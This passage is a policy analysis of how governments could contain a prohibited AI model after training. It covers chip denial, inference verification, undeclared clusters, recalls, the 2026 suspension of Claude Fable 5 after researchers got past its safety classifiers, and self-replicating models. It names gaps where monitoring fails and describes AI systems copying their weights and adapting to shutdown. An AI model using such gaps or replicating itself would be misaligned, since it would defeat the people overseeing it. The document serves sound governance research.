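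These events needn't happen in this order. An engineer could carry the first checkpoint out of the building months before training ends, and a thief could publish the weights before the owner has used them. Governments also differ in which event would be the largest loss for them. One that fears a rival's military research may care most about the successor model, while one that fears terrorists may care most about public release.

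Copying is the hardest event to put a date on, since it can leave no trace outside the building. After the model has been copied elsewhere, Barnett thinks authorities might still be able to stop it spreading if the owner has shared it with only a few others, although they would struggle to verify that they had.

In the eight-month example, the embargo takes effect in month ten, two months too late to prevent the model, and governments should assume that the owner has made copies by then. But if testing and preparation take three months, the owner won't begin to use the model at scale until month eleven, so the embargo is still in time to limit what the owner does with it.

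## Denying the chips needed to run the model

In the eight-month example, the chip embargo takes effect in month ten, when the owner has trained the model but is still testing it. The embargo stops new deliveries, but the owner keeps the chips that trained the model, and those chips can also run it. To stop the owner from using the model, other countries would have to disable chips it already has. How much this would limit the owner depends on how many chips its plans require.

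### What one copy needs

Training takes thousands of chips because developers want to finish within months. Suppose the developer of the half-trillion-weight model trains it on 30 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models read and write. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. The total is

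6 × (5×10^11 weights) × (3×10^13 tokens) = 9×10^25 FLOP.

The earlier training times assume that each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate, about 29,000 H100s would finish training in 90 days, while 16 would take about 450 years.

Those 16 chips can still run the finished model, because running a single copy mainly requires enough memory to hold the weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them (1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5). Sixteen have 1,280 gigabytes in total, which is exactly MIRI's limit for unmonitored clusters. An unmonitored cluster could therefore hold the model and have 280 gigabytes left for the requests in progress.

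The limit is meant to hinder distributed training, and it does much more to hinder that than to prevent people from running a model. Rahman (2026) calculates in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a cluster at the limit could train a model of roughly 91 billion weights by itself. Training at that size uses 14 bytes of memory per weight, because it has to store corrections and running averages as well as the weights. Running a model takes two bytes per weight or fewer, so the same memory can hold a model at least seven times as large.

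The limit still helps a little. Without it, an unmonitored cluster could contain 50 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, which have 4,000 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold three copies of the model with ample memory left to run them. But governments would struggle to lower the limit enough to prevent any copy from fitting. At one byte per weight, a common format, the model shrinks to 500 gigabytes and fits in a standard eight-chip server, which has 640 gigabytes. Rahman sees it as an advantage that the limit is well above such servers and ordinary research workstations.

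### How much work the chips can do

For uses that need many copies at once, such as replacing programmers, the number of chips still matters a great deal.

Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, a third of the number needed to train on one. The computation used to train the model on 30 trillion tokens could therefore generate about 90 trillion. Suppose a "worker" is a copy of the model that writes ten tokens a second, day and night. It would write about 78 million tokens in 90 days, so the chips that trained the model could run more than a million workers for the next 90 days.

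| H100s | Tokens per second | Workers | Time to generate 90 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6,400 | 640 | About 450 years |
| 10,000 | 4 million | 400,000 | About 260 days |
| 29,000 | 11.6 million | 1.16 million | 90 days |

Real inference falls short of this, mainly because the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. The cluster has to read the whole model to generate one token. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so 16 of them can read the one-terabyte model about 54 times a second. Each pass can serve many requests, but every request needs memory for the text it has covered so far. If each request needs 5 gigabytes, which is plausible for 10,000 tokens on a model this size, the spare 280 gigabytes can hold 56 requests. Reading that memory too slows the chips to about 42 passes a second.

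Fifty-six requests at 42 tokens a second each produce about 2,350 tokens a second, or 37% of the figure in the table. The chips also lose time sending data to each other and waiting for work, which lowers output further. But output could be well above 2,350 tokens a second if the model uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, as many recent models do, or stores its weights in a smaller format, which leaves more room for requests.

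On any of these assumptions, 10,000 chips do several hundred times as much work as 16. A few hundred workers could do a lot for a weapons laboratory or a hacking unit, but they couldn't staff a country's software industry. Denying chips therefore limits how much the owner can do with the model but has little effect on whether the owner can use it at all.

### Cutting off the chips within reach

The most direct method is to seize the chips or switch them off. This needs no new technology, only people who know where the chips are and can get into the building. It works on a company whose government cooperates, and on chips that a violator keeps in other countries. If a government itself broke the ban, it can refuse entry, which leaves only pressure or force.

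Barnett describes a voluntary version, in which states power down or disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. He regards this as a last resort because it also ends the lawful use of AI on those chips. It could also disrupt other services run from the same building, such as hospital records or bank payments. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend building AI data centres separately from other computing, which has to be done before a crisis starts.

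Many users rent chips from cloud companies, which can close an account as soon as they decide to or a government orders them to. To do this, the provider needs to know who the customer is and preferably what they are running. Barnett recommends steering small buyers towards renting, since this keeps the hardware in a few large data centres that governments can track. Cutting off cloud access could stop a company or a criminal gang that owns no chips. It would have little effect on a state with its own data centres, and a provider might not look closely at a customer who rents only 16 chips.

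A chip can also be designed to stop working unless an authority regularly renews its licence. If licences last 30 days and the authority refuses to renew them, the chips shut down within a month, even if nobody knows where they are. Rahman notes that current hardware lacks this mechanism and that it can't be added to chips that lack suitable firmware, the built-in software that controls them. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing servers would take one to three years. They estimated two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time needed for those chips to make up most of the stock.

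Expiring licences would be the best tool for disabling chips in a locked building, but they don't work on chips sold without them. They also give whoever controls the renewals power over other countries' computing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which protects against abuse. But a violator among those parties could block the shutdown of its own chips.

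### Checking what lawful chips run

A member state that secretly trained a model may also have hundreds of thousands of lawful chips in monitored clusters, and it could load the model onto some of those. The MIRI draft allows inference on older models, so inspectors who saw chips doing inference would have no obvious reason to object. Barnett writes that once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to look for prohibited kinds of work, such as weapons development or AI research, or verify that chips run only approved models.

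Some of the better ideas for preventing training don't help once a violator has a finished model, because they leave available the computing needed to run it. Scher and Thiergart are optimistic about limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal links and a very slow link to the outside, enough for the text of questions and answers but too slow for the data that chips exchange during training. Such a group could still run several copies of the one-terabyte model and, at the rate in the table, support about 5,000 workers. Chips designed to be good at inference and bad at training have the same problem.

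An approved-model list would close this gap by preventing chips from running any other model. The authority would need secure hardware on nearly all AI chips, a way for each chip to identify the weights it is loading, and an up-to-date list. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this would take two to six years to develop. They thought it would be very difficult even for a model that needs more than 64 advanced chips, and probably infeasible for one that runs on consumer hardware. They added that restricting data-centre chips might still be worthwhile if consumer hardware could run the model only slowly.

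Inspectors could instead let the chips run freely and check the answers afterwards. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program then draws one at random, so two honest runs usually give different text. The method in *DiFR* (2025) fixes the random numbers in advance. The inspector gives the same request to a trusted copy of the declared model, uses the same random numbers and compares the tokens. Rounding differences between chips cause a few mismatches, but a different model should cause many more. In tests, the method needed 300 tokens to distinguish almost perfectly between a model and a copy compressed to four bits per weight. A variant that compares short fingerprints of the calculations inside the model needed only two tokens.

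This is one of the more mature tools, since the code is public and works with vLLM, a popular program for running models. But despite good test results, it is still far from ready for a treaty inspection. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tried related checks on models with 3 to 30 billion weights, and the example model is about 17 times the size of the largest of these. Both sides also have to trust the computers that repeat the calculations, and Scher and Thiergart warn that building a facility both sides trust might take years of collaboration.

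A bigger weakness is that inspectors can check only recorded answers. If 1% of those came from the wrong model, 300 random checks would find at least one 95% of the time, but an operator running a prohibited model wouldn't record its answers. Inspectors therefore also need to account for all of the chips' working time, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate task from verifying the work the operator declares.

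Suppose inspectors can account for 99% of the working time at a site with 10,000 chips. The missing 1% is equivalent to 100 chips, which would need about 71 years to train the example model, so an inspector looking for a training run of that size could safely ignore the gap. But the same 100 chips could run six copies of the finished model, with room for up to 4,000 workers. Inspection methods accurate enough to detect training may therefore be far too loose to detect inference. Even for large-scale uses, Baker and colleagues think that checks built into chips or attached to them can probably be circumvented until much more research is done.

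### Finding undeclared clusters

These checks apply only to clusters that inspectors know exist. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000, and they recommend tracking the chips themselves and relying less on searches for secret buildings. If inspectors knew how many chips had been produced, they could subtract the ones they had accounted for to estimate how many were missing, as inspectors did with Iraq's missiles.

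Any estimate of the total number of AI chips has a margin of error, and even a small share of that total is a lot of chips. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before a deal without leaving unambiguous evidence.

Rahman compares ways of finding a training network made up of many small sites. He rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against non-state groups and moderately effective against states. The checks would time a chip's replies to servers at known places, which limits how far away the chip can be because a signal can't travel faster than light. He rates whistleblower programmes high against non-state groups and low against states. He rates short-notice inspections medium against both, and internet traffic monitoring very low.

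Most of these methods would probably work less well against a single cluster that runs a finished model. A 16-chip cluster might have only two or three operators who could report it, and no connection to any other site. Inspectors also can't visit many rooms. Rahman's precedent is the US-Russian nuclear inspections, which numbered 18 a year. The registry is less affected because it depends on counting chips, and the size of the site makes little difference to the count.

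Large-scale use is easier to notice, partly because someone benefits from it. Scher and Thiergart expect that economic data, scientific publications and private financial records would show when a country was benefiting substantially from AI. But if the country already used lawful AI widely, analysts might struggle to tell which model produced the gains.

### When better answers take more computing

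These calculations treat all tokens as equally useful, but developers can make a model better at hard problems through inference scaling, which means having it write more before it answers. For example, it might reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if progress comes from more computing per answer, the weights become less valuable by themselves, because a thief still has to pay for the chips to run them. The first models to match human experts may also be too expensive to run in large numbers.

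If Ord is right, denying chips becomes more effective. Suppose a difficult research problem takes 10 billion tokens. At the rates in the table, 10,000 chips would finish it in 42 minutes, and 16 chips would take 18 days. An owner reduced from 10,000 chips to 16 would solve about 20 such problems a year instead of 34 a day. That would badly damage a programme that needed thousands of results, but it would hardly protect anyone if the owner needed only one weapon design.

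The benefit of extra chips also depends on how they are used. A large cluster can make thousands of attempts at once, but it has much less of an advantage on a single long chain of reasoning, because each token depends on the ones before it. Sixteen chips could generate such a chain at up to 54 tokens a second, and adding thousands more would increase that speed far less than proportionally.

The owner can also reduce the compute needed per answer. Rahman points out that developers can use more compute for training to use less for inference, or the reverse, and that they often train a model for longer than would otherwise be efficient so that it takes less compute to run. An owner that expected to lose its chips would have a strong reason to do the same. Ord's argument also depends on developers using the extra inference to answer users' questions. If they instead use it to produce training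 examples, the model may learn to reach similar answers in fewer steps, although this requires further training.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that any leverage gained over a particular task by denying chips might not last. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The computing needed to run a model is harder for outsiders to judge, because they can't tell from the price of an answer how many chips produced it. If it fell threefold a year, a task that needed 1,000 chips today would need about 110 in two years and 12 in four. An effective ban on research would slow this decline, unless the owner used the model itself to find improvements.

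Inference scaling probably restores some leverage, mainly over owners that need a lot of difficult work done quickly. It may also help the countries that kept to the agreement, which would have most of the world's chips. By using more computing on each answer, they could bring the results of lawful models closer to those of the prohibited one.

### How long hidden chips last

An embargo becomes more effective over time if chips break and their owner can't replace them. Estimates of how long AI chips last vary widely. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives a range of one to three years. It relies partly on an unnamed Google architect, who blamed heat and electrical stress for the short lifespan. An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily quotes critics who say two or three years, but it also cites a 9% annual failure rate from Meta's work on its Llama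 model. At that rate, about three quarters of the chips would still work after three years.

The short estimates of chip lifespans may partly reflect chips going out of date rather than failing. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an old chip is no longer worth running once its electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output. A covert project doesn't have to compete for customers and can't buy newer chips, so it would keep using the old ones until they failed.

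Some evidence suggests that AI chips already in use could keep working for many years. According to the blogger Sean Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips in constant use. Both companies have an interest in their equipment seeming durable. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* reports that by 2023 the largest cloud companies had also settled on six years as the life of their servers, but this is an accounting assumption that predates most of the spending on AI chips.

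The table shows how many of 10,000 hidden chips would survive at three constant failure rates. The lowest rate comes from an anonymous online comment, quoted by Goedecke, about a university cluster that lost less than 20% of its chips in six years. The highest uses Rahman's figure of one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours during Meta's training of Llama 3.1. This rate is probably too high, because it counts every failure as the permanent loss of a chip, including failures that could have been repaired.

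| Source of the failure rate | Loss per year | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University cluster (Goedecke) | 4% | 9,600 | 8,900 | 8,300 |
| Meta's rate (SpaceDaily) | 9% | 9,100 | 7,500 | 6,200 |
| All hardware failures (Rahman) | 16% | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,200 |

Even in the worst case, the owner could run up to 170,000 workers after five years. Wear is more of a threat to a very small cluster, which stops working once too few chips are left to hold the model. If the cluster has 16 chips, the model needs 13, and each chip has a 9% chance of failing per year, the chance that enough survive is 95% after one year, 42% after three and 9% after five. A few spares would improve those odds considerably, and storing the model at one byte per weight would reduce the number of chips needed to seven.

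Better algorithms could easily outweigh these losses. If the computing needed for a task fell to a third of its previous level in a year, an owner who lost 16% of its chips in that time could still do about two and a half times as much work. Wear therefore helps the other countries mainly if they can keep new methods from reaching the owner. It also benefits them by reducing the number of old chips in the world that work without a licence.

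## Blocking release and commercial deployment

Even if the owner keeps all its chips, other countries can try to stop it from offering the model to others. How well this works depends on how the owner uses the model.

A developer can publish the weights for anyone to download. It can also keep them on servers and sell access, so that customers send requests and receive answers without getting the files. It can give the same kind of access to a few partners, or use the model only internally.

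| Form of deployment | Who holds the weights | What an outside authority can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anyone who downloads them | The files, as soon as they are online | Very little after the first downloads |
| Paid access | The developer, perhaps also its cloud providers | The service, by opening an account | The whole service if the developer is under its authority, otherwise sales on its own territory |
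| Selected partners | Usually the developer | The programme, if someone involved discloses it | The same as for paid access, once it knows |
| Internal use | The developer | Almost nothing without inspectors or informants | Nothing, unless it can control the chips |

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready various tools for a halt are. It identifies no technical obstacle to limiting the publication of weights or restricting access to selected users. Protecting weights from theft would still take significant effort, and models that can run only on particular hardware have not reached even the working prototype stage. Governments can therefore shut down a service with existing tools, but keeping the weights contained is much harder.

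### What a block does to a company

A company trains a model mainly to earn money from it. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the 90-day training run on 29,000 chips in the earlier example costs about $125 million, before salaries and experiments. The company has already spent this money by the time anyone blocks the model, and the block keeps it from earning the money back. Blocking is therefore most useful as a deterrent, which works only if companies expect a block before they start training.

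A block also greatly reduces the number of people who could misuse the model. Suppose a public service has 300 million users and one in a million would attempt a serious attack with it, which makes 300 attackers. If the same share applied to a partner programme with 3,000 users, the chance of even one attacker would be about 0.3%. These numbers are invented, and a determined attacker would try harder than most people to join the programme, but the difference is large enough to matter anyway.

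Closing the service also prevents outsiders from copying some of the model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that distillation means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. A rival can do this without obtaining the weights, so selling access only through servers doesn't prevent it.

Finally, a block gives governments time to strengthen their defences. But the company still has the model and can keep using it for research or to write software, unless the order also forbids this and someone checks that the company complies.

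Blocking release would achieve little against a state that trained a model for its military or intelligence services, because the state would have no sales to lose. It would achieve more if the state also wanted to sell access abroad or let its companies build products on the model. Foreign authorities could at least keep those products out of their own markets.

### What a European recall can require

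The European Commission has had one of the clearest legal powers over finished models since August 2026, when it became able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under *Article 93* of the Act, it may request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

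The Commission's AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Many disputes would probably end this way, with the model still on sale under new conditions.

*Article 3* of the Act defines recall for AI systems, such as products built around a model, but not for models themselves. A recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A withdrawal aims to stop a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market.

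If the Commission applied the same definition to models, a recall would work very well for paid access. The provider would switch off the service, and customers would have no files to return. If the provider had licensed the weights to other companies, it could demand that they return the files or stop using them, but it might have to rely on their word, as the FTC does with its deletion orders. For published weights, the provider could take down the download page and ask everyone to stop using the model. This might satisfy the definition even if no copies were returned, because the definition requires only that a measure aim at one of these results.

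A recall in this sense also doesn't require the provider to delete its own copy. Returning a product to its provider is enough to meet the definition, so the company that trained a prohibited model could still have the model after the recall. If the parties to an international agreement wanted the weights destroyed, they would have to require that separately.

The European Commission's guidance confirms that the Act covers providers anywhere in the world if they place a model on the EU market. Offering a model for free also counts if it is part of a commercial activity. But the definition of a general-purpose model in *Article 3* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The recall power would therefore probably not cover a company that used a prohibited model only for its own research, or a government that never offered its model to anyone.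 The Act also doesn't ban training above any particular size, so the EU would probably have to write an international limit into its own law before it could recall a model just for breaking that limit.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In 2026, the US government and AI companies restricted several finished models. These cases show how a block works in practice, though none was a treaty violation, since no treaty limits training.

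The American company Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of partners who would use it to defend against cyberattacks. They differed mainly in their safeguards. Fable 5 ran with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions.

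Three days later, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both versions. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and had to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both versions for everyone that night.

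The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

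*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method enabled a working cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that every other model it tested, including some of its own older and weaker ones, could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from attackers, but much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted.

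There may have been other reasons for the order. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) relayed a report, based on one unnamed source, that officials also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that some observers saw the order as punishment, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic over the military's use of its models.

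On 26 June, the government let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before.

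Anthropic kept the weights throughout the suspension. The order restricted who could access the models but didn't require the company to delete anything. Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access too. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter of 26 June that allowed them to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic doesn't say in its posts whether its American employees kept using the models in the meantime. The order allowed them to, and it would have been hard to test the new classifier properly without running Fable 5.

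The block took effect within hours, compared with four months in the chip-embargo example. But the US government had authority over the company, the company obeyed, and the customers had no weights to hide. Even a short suspension can be expensive for the company. Anthropic had recently filed confidentially to go public after a funding round valued it at $965 billion, and Kahn suggests the order could make investors doubt whether the company could stay at the forefront.

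The government acted this quickly by relying on a doubtful legal basis. Export law clearly covers giving technology to foreigners, but it is much less clear that letting a model answer their questions counts as giving them the model. The Harvard Law Review points out that the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. One provision cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from a specific set of countries, yet the order covered nearly all foreigners. In May 2025, the government had also rescinded an earlier rule on exporting model weights. The order was challenged in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

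A government that expects to block a prohibited model would do better to settle these questions beforehand. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein argues that if the federal government wants to switch models on and off, Congress needs to create a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic also said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, if a transparent and fair legal process governed that power.

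### Models held back from the public

Anthropic had already restricted its Mythos models by choice. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the company first offered Mythos only to key partners so that they could secure important software before others got similar tools. This reduced the number of users, but Anthropic still had the weights, and no outside limit applied to its own use of them. The later export order restricted that use, but only for foreign staff.

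After the order, even the partner programme depended on the government's approval. When Anthropic made Fable 5 public again, it still limited Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations while it negotiated access for more partners. A block can therefore apply to only some users or some versions of a model. Authorities can allow a version with strong safeguards and restrict a less guarded one, but this works only if the developer runs both on servers it controls, because anyone who has the weights can run them without the classifiers.

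The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default. As Gold describes it, the request concerned the model's release, so OpenAI could still have kept the weights and used them itself.

All these restrictions applied to lawful models that the companies had announced. If a treaty prohibited the model, the government with authority over the developer might itself have ordered the training. Other governments could then close their own markets to the model, but they couldn't expect the developer to switch it off in response to a letter.

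### When the weights get out

A block on deployment becomes much weaker once the weights are outside the developer's control. That can happen if they are published or stolen or, in the future, if a model copies itself.

Publication is the easiest to notice and probably the hardest to undo. Suppose 10,000 people download a model before the authorities take down the page, and 99.9% of them later agree to delete it. Ten people still have it, and any of them can repost it. Barnett writes that it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running the model if it fits on an unmonitored cluster. The half-trillion-weight example would fit on one.

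Export controls may also stop applying once a model's weights are published. American export rules exempt software that its makers have already distributed widely, according to the Harvard Law Review. Reddie adds that models with published weights have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can practically contain them. The US government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad in the 1990s, and a security researcher quoted by Kahn says that such efforts have generally failed.

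After a model is published, authorities could still order large download sites to remove it, tell cloud companies not to run it, and forbid businesses from selling products based on it. These measures would deter casual users and most companies. They would do much less to stop a criminal group with its own chips, which is often the kind of user governments fear most.

Theft may give the weights to only one new holder, but unlike publication, it can go unnoticed. Barnett mentions side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a chip's physical behaviour, such as its power use, without needing permission to read the files. A thief could also bribe an employee or break into the network. The victim might learn of the theft only when someone used the model, and might then keep quiet, especially if reporting the theft would reveal that it had trained a prohibited model.

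Like a recall, a block on commercial deployment leaves thieves fewer copies to steal, because the developer does not need to put the weights on several cloud platforms. Neither the violator nor its rivals want a third party to have the model, so they could cooperate on security even while they argued about whether the model should exist.

In the third case, the model could spread without a human taking the files. Barnett describes future systems that could obtain computing power, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Researchers call this autonomous replication and adaptation. Such a system might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm. But if it were also catastrophically dangerous, Barnett writes, shutting it down could be extraordinarily difficult.

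Such a system could copy its files quickly, but each copy would need chips to run on, about 13 H100s for the half-trillion-weight model. The system would have to rent them, take over someone else's or persuade a person to provide them. Cloud companies could look for unexplained use and close accounts. They would need to act quickly and in many countries at once, because any copy they missed could start again elsewhere.

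Barnett cites a 2025 study by Vermeer at the American research organisation RAND, which explored extreme countermeasures against a system like this. They include shutting down the global internet and disrupting electronics on the ground with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, which are bursts of energy from a nuclear explosion far above the Earth. Barnett warns that even these might not be enough, for instance because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

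Shutting down the internet might not contain the model. It would require network operators in nearly every country to cooperate, including those in the country that built the model. A shutdown would stop copies from spreading or communicating over the network, but a copy inside a working data centre could keep running. The authorities would also lose much of their ability to find copies and coordinate a response, and the remaining copies could resume spreading once the network came back.

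The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion reaches only places within the explosion's line of sight. At an altitude of 400 kilometres, that is about 3% of the Earth's surface, so covering the whole planet would take more than 30 explosions, even if their areas didn't overlap. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack. The pulses could also damage power grids and the hospitals and water systems that depend on them, while a copy of the model on a disconnected drive in a shielded room would probably survive.

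## Limiting further training and the building of successors

The owner of a prohibited model can keep improving it after the original training run ends. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to how cheap such improvements can be, and developers now depend on them. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later training alone. Countries that can't remove a prohibited model may still be able to limit how much it improves and stop its owner from using it to build a stronger one.

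### What a little computing can change

The cheapest ways to improve the model involve no training. The owner can connect it to a search engine or a laboratory's database, let it run the code it writes, or give it better instructions. A limit on training doesn't affect these changes, because they don't alter the model's weights.

Fine-tuning changes the weights by the same procedure as pretraining, at the same six operations per weight for each token, but on a small set of examples chosen for one purpose. To remove a model's refusals, someone might use 10,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests it would normally turn down. At 500 tokens each, that makes five million tokens, and the half-trillion-weight model would need

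6 × (5×10^11 weights) × (5×10^6 tokens) = 1.5×10^19 FLOP,

or about one six-millionth of its original training. The owner of a prohibited model may never have trained it to refuse anything, so this matters more for thieves and for people who download published weights.

Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the model has to generate its attempts before learning from them. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts eight operations per weight for each token, two to generate it and six to train on it. Two complete runs in the paper, both on small models, took about 7×10^19 and 9×10^19 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could complete either run in under four hours.

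The owner can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model, the student, on the prohibited model's outputs. Suppose the prohibited model writes 10 billion tokens of worked solutions, and the owner trains a student with 50 billion weights on them. Writing the solutions takes 10^22 operations, and training the student takes 3×10^21 more. The student would probably be weaker than its teacher at most things, but it would take up 100 gigabytes and fit on two H100s.

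The table applies these rates to the half-trillion-weight model, which took 9×10^25 FLOP to train. The times assume 4×10^14 useful operations per chip per second, as before.

| Change | Tokens | FLOP | Share of original training | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | 5 million | 1.5×10^19 | 0.00002% | 40 minutes |
| Fine-tuning for a new task | 1 billion | 3×10^21 | 0.003% | 5 days |
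| Distillation into a smaller model | 10 billion | 1.3×10^22 | 0.01% | 24 days |
| Short reinforcement learning run | 25 billion | 10^23 | 0.1% | 6 months |
| Long reinforcement learning run | 2 trillion | 8×10^24 | 9% | 40 years |

Real models show a similar spread. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens and took 6×10^23 FLOP, around 20% of the compute used in pretraining. Reinforcement learning took about 10^23 FLOP for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, under 1% of pretraining compute, and below 10^20 FLOP for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, under 0.01%.

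Before reinforcement learning, both of the cheaper models were trained on another model's output. Nvidia used DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used OpenAI's o3-mini for Phi-4-reasoning. Both models then scored impressively on benchmarks, but Epoch AI warns that their costs may not indicate the cost of advancing the frontier. A violator whose model is already the best in the world has no stronger model's output to train on, so its costs would probably be closer to DeepSeek's, or higher.

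A developer can make substantial progress by further training somebody else's finished weights, as Cursor, a company that makes programming software, did with Composer 2. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It continued pretraining the model on a large amount of code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. The resulting model scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Cursor's previous model had scored 47.9, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

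Tests of a prohibited model may underestimate what it could do if its owner trained it further. Some researchers have argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. If so, a government could learn a stolen or hidden model's limits by giving it many attempts at each problem. But Cursor found that the best of several attempts improved during training along with the average attempt, which suggests that the model also learned to solve new problems.

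Big improvements can take a lot of computing, though. Cursor built its next model, Composer 2.5, from the same Kimi weights, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85% of the total computing went into Cursor's own training. If that newsletter is right, Cursor used nearly six times as much computing to improve the model as Moonshot had used to make it.

### Testing the MIRI limit

The MIRI draft bans further training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had already taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Many have published weights, so the drafters don't think governments can stop people from using them, but they do think governments can prevent large modifications.

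At $2 an hour for an H100, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing in January 2025 that spending $1 million on reinforcement learning instead of $100,000 was "enough to get huge gains". The 10^23 limit falls between those two figures, so for models of that generation it would have allowed the $100,000 run but prohibited the $1 million run that Amodei credited with the gains.

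It would also have prohibited DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, which was about six times the limit. Llama-Nemotron Ultra's run was roughly at the limit, and Phi-4-reasoning's was less than a thousandth of it. Removing a model's refusals, teaching it a narrow task and distilling it into a smaller model all fall well below the limit.

The limit is hard to enforce on small clusters. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone may own without monitoring, can perform

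16 × (4×10^14 FLOP per second) × (3.15×10^7 seconds) ≈ 2×10^23 FLOP

in a year. An unmonitored cluster could therefore break the limit in six months. It would pass 10^22 operations, the point at which the owner has to report the run, after only 18 days. With 8-bit arithmetic and the drafters' own assumptions, it would reach the limit in about 73 days.

Reinforcement learning would take longer than this, because chips run less efficiently while a model is writing its attempts. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their rated speed in pretraining and fine-tuning but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At 10%, the 16 chips would need two years to reach the limit.

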